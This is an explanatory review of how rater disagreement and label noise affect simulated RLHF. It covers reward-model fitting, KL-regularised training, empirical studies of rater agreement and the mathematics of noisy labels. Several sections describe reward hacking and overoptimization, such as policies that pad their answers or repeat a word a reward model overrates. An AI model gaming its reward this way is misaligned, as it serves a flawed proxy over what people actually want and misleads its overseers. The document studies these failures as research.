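# Rater disagreement in simulations of training from human feedback

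## How feedback training is simulated and what disagreement means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs, for goals that nobody can write down as a rule. Chatbot developers use it to shape the tone, format and helpfulness of answers. The raters who supply these judgments often contradict one another and sometimes contradict themselves. Researchers studying RLHF frequently replace the raters with a second model, which usually gives the same judgment each time it is shown the same pair of answers. How well such an experiment can show what goes wrong with real raters depends on what disagreement contributes to the failures.

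### From two answers to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example that can illustrate the whole process. A user asks how to improve their sleep. Answer A is one sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, a dark and quiet bedroom, and no late caffeine. Answer B is several times longer, with headings, a numbered list for tonight, daily habits with a reason for each, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Both answers give sensible advice.

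Each rater compares the two answers and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. When several people have judged the same pair, the developers must decide what to do with conflicting labels. Shorter accounts of the method leave out this step, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists it as one of four. Developers usually take a majority vote. If seven of ten raters pick B, they record "B" and drop the three labels for A before training begins. They can also keep all ten labels.

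The labels then go into a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by making the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over the dataset.

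With all ten labels kept, the gap that best fits the sleep pair is r_B − r_A = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, though a real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of pairs and would not match this value exactly. If all ten raters had chosen B, every increase in the gap would lower the loss a little more, and only the limits of the model and the length of training would keep the gap from growing. In the Bradley-Terry model, then, the split among raters determines the size of the gap, regardless of which raters chose which answer. Seven people who always want the long answer and three who always want the short one produce the same fit as ten people who each pick the long one seven times in ten.

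Last comes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. Its training maximizes

proxy reward − β × KL divergence

averaged over prompts and over the answers that the policy gives. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, a substitute for what raters really want. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the probability the policy gives an answer minus the log of the probability the starting model gave it. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses the same trade as a budget, with the proxy reward to be maximized while the divergence stays below a limit K.

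The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(proxy reward / β)

Suppose the starting model gives only A and B, equally often. With a gap of 0.85 and β = 1, the trained model gives B 70% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, it gives B about 4,800 times for every A, even though the raters were split seven to three and none of them mislabeled anything.

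Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against the proxy reward, but without further training. The system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Experimenters like this method because its divergence from the starting model depends only on n. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model, so any errors or disagreement in the labels still affect the policy.

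### Overoptimization, reward hacking and mode collapse

Simulations detect failure by comparing the proxy reward with a second score, called the gold reward, which they treat as the truth. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls. For example, a reward model learns from pairs like the sleep one that longer answers win, and the policy's advice then grows longer than anyone wants to read. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe this mechanism in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Length tracks quality among the answers the reward model saw in training, but not among the answers that optimization later produces. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy does improve on the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong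 measure.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in ways that do not serve the true goal. For example, a policy might repeat a rare word because a quirk of the reward model scores it highly. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking, and it is the part that researchers can plot in simulations.

Mode collapse concerns the variety of a model's answers more than their quality. A model has collapsed when it puts almost all its probability on a few kinds of response, for example when a thousand people ask about sleep and all get the same list with headings. Lambert calls the pressure behind this "mode seeking". The objective averages over the policy's own answers, so a good kind of answer that the policy has stopped giving barely affects the average. A model can collapse without overoptimizing. If the gold reward also favors the list with headings,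 the model's gold score can rise throughout the collapse.

### Putting a model in the rater's place

The most obvious reason to replace human raters with models is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. Studies of overoptimization need many labels because, as Gao and colleagues explain, the effects are small and fitting a curve requires measurements at many points.

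Simulation also makes experiments easier to repeat. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn from preferences, argue that waiting for human input makes it impractical to compare candidate algorithms quickly. They add that nobody has access to a person's true reward function, which is probably the more fundamental reason for simulating raters. With a simulated rater, the researcher defines the true reward function and can check the gold score of any output at any stage of training.

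The gold reward commonly comes from either a large reward model or a general language model prompted to act as judge. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters, taken from earlier OpenAI work on human labels, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the labels for validation, fitted smaller proxy models to the rest, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with the large model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead prompted the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to grade answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its grades, used those judges to supply the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained policies at the end. For the training labels, they ran gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its most probable next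 word.

Both designs aim at a deterministic judge, a simulated rater that always gives the same label to the same pair. The practice goes back to the start of the modern method. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports some experiments with contractors and others with a "synthetic oracle", which always preferred the clip of behavior that had earned more true reward. Lee and colleagues place this judge at one end of a scale, set by a constant that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. When the constant is zero, the rater chooses at random, and as it grows without limit, the rater becomes deterministic.

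The gold model of Gao and colleagues always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so small and large differences in score produce the same label. They acknowledge that these labels are miscalibrated because the gold model's confidence is lost, and they rescale the proxy scores afterwards. The gold model also cannot be wrong, because its scores define what is right. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between labels and what people actually intend. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, replacing people with a model changes the kind of error in the labels as well as the amount.

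### Four reasons why labels conflict

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the usual formal model of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where a label y depends on a human H, an example x and random noise ε. They warn that reality differs from this model in several ways. An important difference here is that the model has a single human with a single reward function. Any conflict between labels therefore has to go into ε, which ends up combining at least four different things.

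One source of disagreement is the slip, where a rater who prefers the long answer about sleep clicks on the short one out of boredom or haste, or because the job pays by the item. If asked again, the rater will probably give the intended label.

A near tie is different because the rater has almost no preference, as when two versions of the long answer differ by one heading. The label is then close to random. Asking again gives another nearly random label, and rating more carefully would not help.

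Raters also disagree when a request is underspecified. "How can I improve my sleep quality?" could come from someone who wants a quick tip or from someone with months of insomnia, and raters who imagine different people will choose different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a server and lists its strengths, while the other prints a database prompt and waits for input. Each fits a reasonable reading of the request, and one more sentence from the user would have made clear which was wanted.

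Lasting differences in values or taste would still be there even with that extra sentence. One rater likes short prose, another likes headings, and each would make the same choice next week. The examples in Zhang and colleagues range from trivial to serious: how long an answer should be about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, which of two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans is nicer, and whether an assistant should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet or refuse.

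Other researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently. Zhang and colleagues sort ten causes into four classes (underspecified tasks, response style, refusals, errors), after setting aside pairs on which all the raters recorded ties or only slight preferences. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, group the sources by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater. They also describe an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues that is close to the one used here. It covers sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, but has no separate category for near ties. The categories overlap in any scheme. Xu and Jurgens point out that an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by background, so that ambiguity and identity act together. For simulation, their most useful distinction is between systematic variation,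 which a model could in principle learn, and random variation, which it could not.

Rater disagreement means that different raters label the same pair differently, for whatever reason. Within-rater inconsistency means that one rater labels the same pair differently on different occasions. Label noise is narrower than either, because the term applies only if there is a true preference that a label can depart from. Slips are label noise, but a lasting difference in taste counts as noise only if someone has already decided whose taste is the true one.

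Most simulations that include disagreement reverse a deterministic judge's labels at random with some fixed probability. Lee and colleagues use a 10% flip rate for a teacher that makes mistakes, and a separate teacher that marks near ties as equal. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, use flips to imitate the inconsistency of a single rater. Random flipping imitates mistakes that are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one and are independent of other raters' mistakes. Real mistakes can be correlated, as when raters who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints drift as a group towards evasive answers, an example given by Casper and colleagues. Simulating near ties requires a flip rate that rises as the score gap shrinks, which drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model provides. No flip rate reproduces disagreement caused by an underspecified request or a difference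 in taste, because the flips don't reflect any simulated rater's consistent preference, such as one for short answers.

Pooled labels on one pair of answers cannot show whether disagreement comes from random error or from different preferences. Suppose a simulated judge always prefers the long answer about sleep (B) to the short one (A), but its label is flipped at random 30% of the time. On average, seven labels in ten favor B, the same share as in a population where three people in ten prefer short answers. The fitted reward gap is 0.85 in both cases, and the trained policy is the same. A policy that always gives B matches the judge's preference in the first case, but in the second it gives three users in ten the answer they liked less. Labels on many pairs, with a record of who gave each, could separate the two cases, because a person's taste recurs across pairs and random flips do not.

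### Three claims about disagreement

The strongest claim about rater disagreement is that overoptimization, reward hacking and mode collapse occur only when it is present. If so, a simulation with a deterministic judge would show none of these failures, and a clean result from one would not reassure anyone training on human labels. This claim is also the easiest to refute, because it takes only one sound experiment in which the judge never varies and the gold reward falls while the proxy reward climbs. That would refute the claim only for the failure observed, so mode collapse would need its own test.

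A more modest claim is that the failures occur even without disagreement, but disagreement makes them stronger or brings them on earlier. Testing this requires paired runs that share a gold reward, a starting model and an optimization method, and differ only in the labels. The runs can then be compared on the divergence, or the n in best-of-n, at which the gold reward peaks, the height of that peak, and the drop beyond it. A noisy label carries less information than a clean one, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats both the gold reward and its turning point as dependent on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. An experiment that adds flips without adding labels is, for the reasons above, an experiment on slips, and it may show only what a smaller clean dataset would have shown.

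The remaining claim is that researchers need disagreement among raters to measure whom the failures hurt. A single judge yields one gold score per answer. If that judge prefers the headed list, a policy that gives everyone the headed list looks like a success, and further measurement with the same judge won't reveal the people who wanted one sentence. To find them, a simulation needs raters with different lasting preferences and a separate gold score for each. This claim could be true even if the other two are false and training goes wrong in the same way and at the same point whatever the labels look like. A researcher interested in average quality can accept one score, but work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make a model serve people with different values and preferences without reducing them to one average, studies the very differences that a single score leaves out.

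## How often human raters disagree, and why

Two people judging the same pair of responses commonly picked the same one only 60 to 75% of the time in the preference datasets behind the first widely used RLHF systems. OpenAI collected these labels for its summarization models (2020) and InstructGPT (2022), and Anthropic collected them for an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless (2022). These figures are dated because the responses came from much weaker models than today's, but they are still a useful first target for a simulated panel of raters.

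### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, so a raw rate of 60% is closer to guessing than it sounds. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If raters choose the two responses equally often overall, chance agreement is 50%, so raw agreement rates of 60% and 75% correspond to kappas of 0.2 and 0.5.

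Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two students judging each pair. The students could choose either response or neither, and they gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. Chance alone would produce about 36% agreement, given how often they used each option. The reported kappa is 0.40, weighted to penalize opposite choices more than a disagreement between one response and "neither". If "neither" counts as compatible with any choice, agreement rises to 81%, so the two students picked opposite responses on about a fifth of the pairs.

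Agreement rates can also be converted into flip rates if all raters share one true preference on every pair and each label flips independently with probability e. Two raters then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 75% corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%, and agreement of 60% to about 28%. The 10% flip rate in B-Pref, the benchmark with simulated robots, would give 82% agreement. Other patterns of disagreement can produce the same average, since raters who are unanimous on half the pairs and toss coins on the other half also agree 75% of the time.

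### What raters disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference. Zhang and colleagues also restored the samples with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

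A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that test, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The kappas for the two datasets are 0.27 and 0.39. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the alternative. Near ties can't easily explain those cases, because a rater facing a near tie should report a weak preference.

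Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how well they agreed. The table gives the share of diverging pairs that showed each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
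| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

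Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier researchers found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer answers, and Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often differ in how much detail they want. They conclude that more than three quarters of disagreements involve matters such as length, technical level or an underspecified request, and that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation error.

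The coding supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It identifies a difference between two responses that reasonable people might disagree about, but it can't establish that the same rater would make the same choice tomorrow. Only the last category, where a rater may have missed an error in a response, allows for rater mistakes. If a rater clicked carelessly on a pair of responses that differed in length, the coders would probably put the disagreement under "length". The coders also disagreed with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

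Automatic estimates of label noise face the same difficulty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the samples in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human choices. It flagged only 3.6% in HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), 6.1% in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which mixes human and model labels.

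The format of the data probably matters a good deal, since differences in raters' care are unlikely to account for a range that wide. Pan and colleagues predict a label for each response on its own, but the Anthropic and SHP labels record which of two responses won, so a good answer that lost to a better one has a label that looks wrong. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback avoid this problem because they have a score for every response. A flagged label may also reflect a near tie or a minority taste, so these percentages shouldn't be used as flip rates in a simulation.

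### Differences that last

Some datasets record who gave each rating, so researchers can check whether the same raters tend to disagree with the others across items. For the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

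Agreement within racial and ethnic groups differed, though the ranking depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most on inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues counted the share who gave the most popular answer. The rankings can differ when a group gives one answer much more often than any other, which raises both its raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

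In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A statistical model using the raters' demographics and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when it included combinations of traits. A separate model using features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm involved, explained 27.3%.

Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data lies between prompts, which limits what any rater trait could explain. They also find that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Still, a simulation that derived every judgment from a rater's age, gender and political party would miss most of the differences between people.

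Group differences can also change direction from one item to the next. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) study polarization, where ratings cluster around separate peaks instead of one. Gender and race consistently accounted for some of the polarization across four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. But if women rate one comment as more toxic than men do and the next as less toxic, pooling the comments cancels the two effects. A simulation that makes each group stricter by a fixed amount would not reproduce this pattern.

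The effect of country is similarly limited. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which were written to vary along a dimension of values, such as from traditional and religious to secular. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side. A simulation with one typical rater per country would therefore miss much of the variation.

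Agreement rates also depend on which responses raters see, since raters can't disagree about religious and secular advice if every response is secular. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four responses from the same language model, none expressed traditional values about 85% of the time, averaged over 21 models. When they asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, 60% of sets included traditional values.

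They used that method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, enough to look for recurring tastes. An agreement rate measured on near-identical responses would not apply to a dataset like this one.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, rating the responses on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. Participants wrote their own prompts, which made the data broader but means there is no agreement rate on shared items. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values, which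 had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

These stated preferences last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 of the participants the instructions they had written two years earlier for an ideal AI model, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Showing people their own words encourages them to agree, and nearly half the participants chose to edit the text, though most edits were small.

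Individual judgments were harder to use. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each participant. In blind comparisons among four models, participants ranked the personalized model first in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one first in 28.5%. The personalized model scored about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gain may have been small because people's tastes in responses overlap more than their stated principles suggest, or because PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person was too few to learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

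### Labels that change when the question is asked again

In the same experiment, participants both rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. The students who re-labeled Anthropic's data were similarly inconsistent. They judged the same pairs in two formats, once by scoring each response and once by choosing between them, and Dsouza and Kovatchev report that a student's two judgments matched 60% of the time. Two different students using the same format agreed about as often.

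Changing the format does not cleanly repeat a judgment, because equal scores become "no preference". Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study of repeated judgments by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A rater with a fixed preference would be this inconsistent if they had a 15% chance of choosing against it, independently each time. At that rate, two raters with identical preferences would agree only about 75% of the time. In principle, inconsistency within raters could by itself explain the upper end of the historical range, but not agreement as low as 60%.

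Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further, arguing that many labels reflect no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people asked about an unfamiliar issue often give an opinion on the spot and a different one months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper warns that developers who treat either kind of answer as a settled value would preserve a diversity of views that doesn't exist.

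Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected the cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases illustrate instability but don't show how common it is. PRISM participants also often rated several responses side by side, and a greeting may score lower next to a better one.

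Raters sometimes score the same request differently when its wording changes. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judge to make the same request in different words. Raters' scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. The percentages come from only three pairs and could be quite different for other prompts.

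The paper's best-known finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. No PluriHarms rater judged the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across prompts on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy. They divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But the prompts were designed to range from harmless to extreme, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme can also get a high ratio.

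The flips come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The headline figure of 18.7% apparently comes from adding these to get 28 prompts. But the claim describes removing the inconsistent raters, which accounts for only 17 of them.

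What the filter removes is also open to dispute. Raters in the less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But the filter may equally pick out people with a more lenient view of harm, in which case the flipped labels show what happens when a developer discards a minority opinion. Giving the same raters the same prompts again would help decide between these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

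### What a few raters can hide

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, and some have one. People split seven to three on the pair of answers about sleep from the previous section. Three raters drawn at random will all agree 37% of the time, which makes the pair look uncontroversial. With five raters, the chance of unanimity falls to 17%, but the majority will still pick the less popular answer 16% of the time.

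When a panel is small, the choice of raters can also affect which system ranks first. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how well language models pick emojis, three people rated every item, and leaving out either of two of them changed which model came first. Differences in raters' overall generosity accounted for 29% of the random variation, and differences in how they responded to particular items accounted for another 23%. Three raters on an unusual task can only illustrate the point, but the distinction is relevant to preference labels because a generous rater raises both scores in a pair and leaves the choice unchanged, while a rater who responds differently to particular items can reverse it.

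Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examine what goes wrong when analysts ignore who gave each rating. They resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one of which they had deliberately made slightly worse. One method treated each item's ratings as unrelated to those of other items, while another accounted for the same people rating many items and bringing their leanings to each one.

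On the DICES conversations, comparing models by accuracy with 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 under the first method and 0.045 under the second. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. On a set of social media comments rated in batches, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, and on DICES most measures worked best with 40 to 100. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos put the number needed to attribute polarization to groups lower, at no more than about 20 raters per comment.

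Both studies concern evaluation, but the statistical problem also applies to training data. Ten thousand labels from 20 people contain less information about the public than the same number from 2,000 people. A simulation that draws each label flip independently behaves like the larger panel, even if it is supposed to represent only a few raters.

### What a simulation would have to match

The overall agreement rate is the easiest human measurement to reproduce, because a simulation can match it with a single flip rate. The right agreement rate to target depends on which responses raters compare, since two samples from one model give them less to disagree about than responses chosen to differ in values.

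Simulated raters must also disagree on the same kinds of items as real raters. In PluriHarms, disagreement was greatest for prompts of middling to high harm and lower for prompts that nearly everyone found harmless. Drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model reproduces some of this pattern. Two simulated raters agree half the time when the responses' scores are equal, 58% of the time at the sleep pair's gap of 0.85, and 91% of the time at a gap of 3. But a single score per response cannot represent pairs on which some people strongly prefer one response and others strongly prefer the other, which made up 11 to 15% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied.

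Simulations have the most trouble matching how consistently each rater repeats a choice. Asking each rater about the sleep pair twice would show whether the seven-to-three split comes from random flips or from differing tastes. Raters whose labels flip at random 30% of the time would give the same answer twice 58% of the time, while raters with fixed tastes would always do so.

Real raters probably disagree partly because their preferences differ and partly because they make slips. Suppose they repeat their own choices 75% of the time and agree with one another 65% of the time. If slips are independent, any two raters share an underlying preference on about 80% of pairs and truly differ on the rest. A simulation could reproduce that mixture by giving each rater a lasting preference and a slip rate. These are hard to set from data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the more widely used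 preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person.

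## Theory: what noisy labels do to a reward that is then maximized

If random mistakes caused all the disagreement in the early preference datasets, raters would have mislabeled roughly 15 to 28% of pairs. Independent mistakes at that rate mostly increase the number of labels a reward model needs. Other kinds of error do more damage, including errors that all raters share.

### Random flips shrink the signal and keep the order

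Let P be the probability that a rater means to choose response A over response B, and let each label flip with probability e, whatever the pair. A recorded label favors A if the rater meant A and the label survived, or if the rater meant B and the label flipped:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). As long as e is below one half, the recorded labels lean the same way as the raters, but the lean is multiplied by 1 − 2e. When 25% of labels are flipped, a pair that raters would split 60 to 40 appears in the data as 55 to 45.

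Detecting a smaller lean takes more labels. With n labels on a close pair, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√n, so a lean of 0.10 reaches two standard errors after 100 labels and a lean of 0.05 only after 400. For close pairs, a flip rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is four at 25% flips and about two and five at the 15% and 28% rates. When raters would be unanimous, one clean label is enough to identify the preferred response, and flips increase the number needed by a much larger proportion.

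Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor in *Provably Robust DPO* for a language model trained directly on flipped labels. Their error bound grows as 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, so keeping the bound constant takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples. The result assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and uses it to correct the training loss. The corrected loss is (1 − e) times the loss for the recorded label minus e times the loss for the reversed label, all divided by 1 − 2e, so the effects of the flips cancel on average.

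Without a correction, flips shrink the gaps between scores, and large gaps shrink by a greater proportion. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the preference, and P′ cannot exceed 1 − e. At 25% flips, no gap fitted to a single pair can exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. A true gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1, while a true gap of 5 shrinks to 1.08. For the gap of 5, if the starting model gives both responses equally often and β = 1, clean labels produce a policy that favors the better response by 148 to 1, and flipped labels produce one that favors it by 3 to 1. At the same β, flips leave the policy closer to the starting model. An experimenter who compares clean and noisy labels at a fixed β may attribute to the noise an effect that comes from weaker optimization.

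Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that with enough labels, a model can order nearly all new examples correctly even at flip rates approaching one half. For their bound to hold, the flip rate must be below one half by a margin proportional to √(ln N / N), where N is the number of labels, so the required margin is about eight times smaller with 100,000 labels than with 1,000. Their proof assumes that the examples form two well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation, and the number of labels needed rises steeply when the clusters overlap. Nearly the same bound holds when labels are uncertain mainly on close pairs.

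### The winner's curse

A reward model that orders most pairs correctly can still give poor results when its score is maximized. Maximization selects high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the model's error happens to be large and positive. At an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from the person who overestimated most. This is called the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-n sampling.

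Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Write X for the true reward and Z for an error independent of it, both normally distributed with an average of zero, and let the proxy reward be X + Z. Then

expected true reward = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If truth and error have equal variances, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5, because half of a high score is typically error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for an AI system that keeps whichever change to itself scored highest. It equates this shrinkage with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage passes to their offspring.

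The table applies the formula to best-of-n sampling, with variances of 1 for both truth and error.

| Responses drawn | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward | True reward with an error-free proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The error reduces the improvement by 29% at every n, and a system with the noisy proxy must draw 100 responses to match an error-free one that draws 16. The expected true reward still rises with n, because the ratio of variances is always positive and a higher proxy score therefore means a higher expected true reward. Collecting more labels reduces Var(Z) and moves the ratio towards one.

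Gao and colleagues note that if independent, normally distributed error were the only problem, the gold reward could only rise with the proxy reward, but in their experiments it rose and then fell. Their gold model labeled every pair, and no labels were flipped, so the fall needs another explanation.

### What can turn a gain into a loss

Rare, very large errors can make the true reward fall as more responses are sampled, even if the errors are independent of the true reward. Suppose a reward model is exact except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one response in a thousand, and true rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected true reward of about 2.3, because so small a sample rarely contains a glitch. A sample of 3,000 usually contains a few glitched responses, which outscore the rest regardless of quality, and the expected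 true reward drops to about 0.9. With 10,000 responses it rises again to 1.5, because the highest-scoring response is now the best of about ten glitched ones.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that under best-of-n sampling, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem holds if the true reward also changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. It does not hold for every true reward, because in the glitch example the true reward changes direction twice as n grows.

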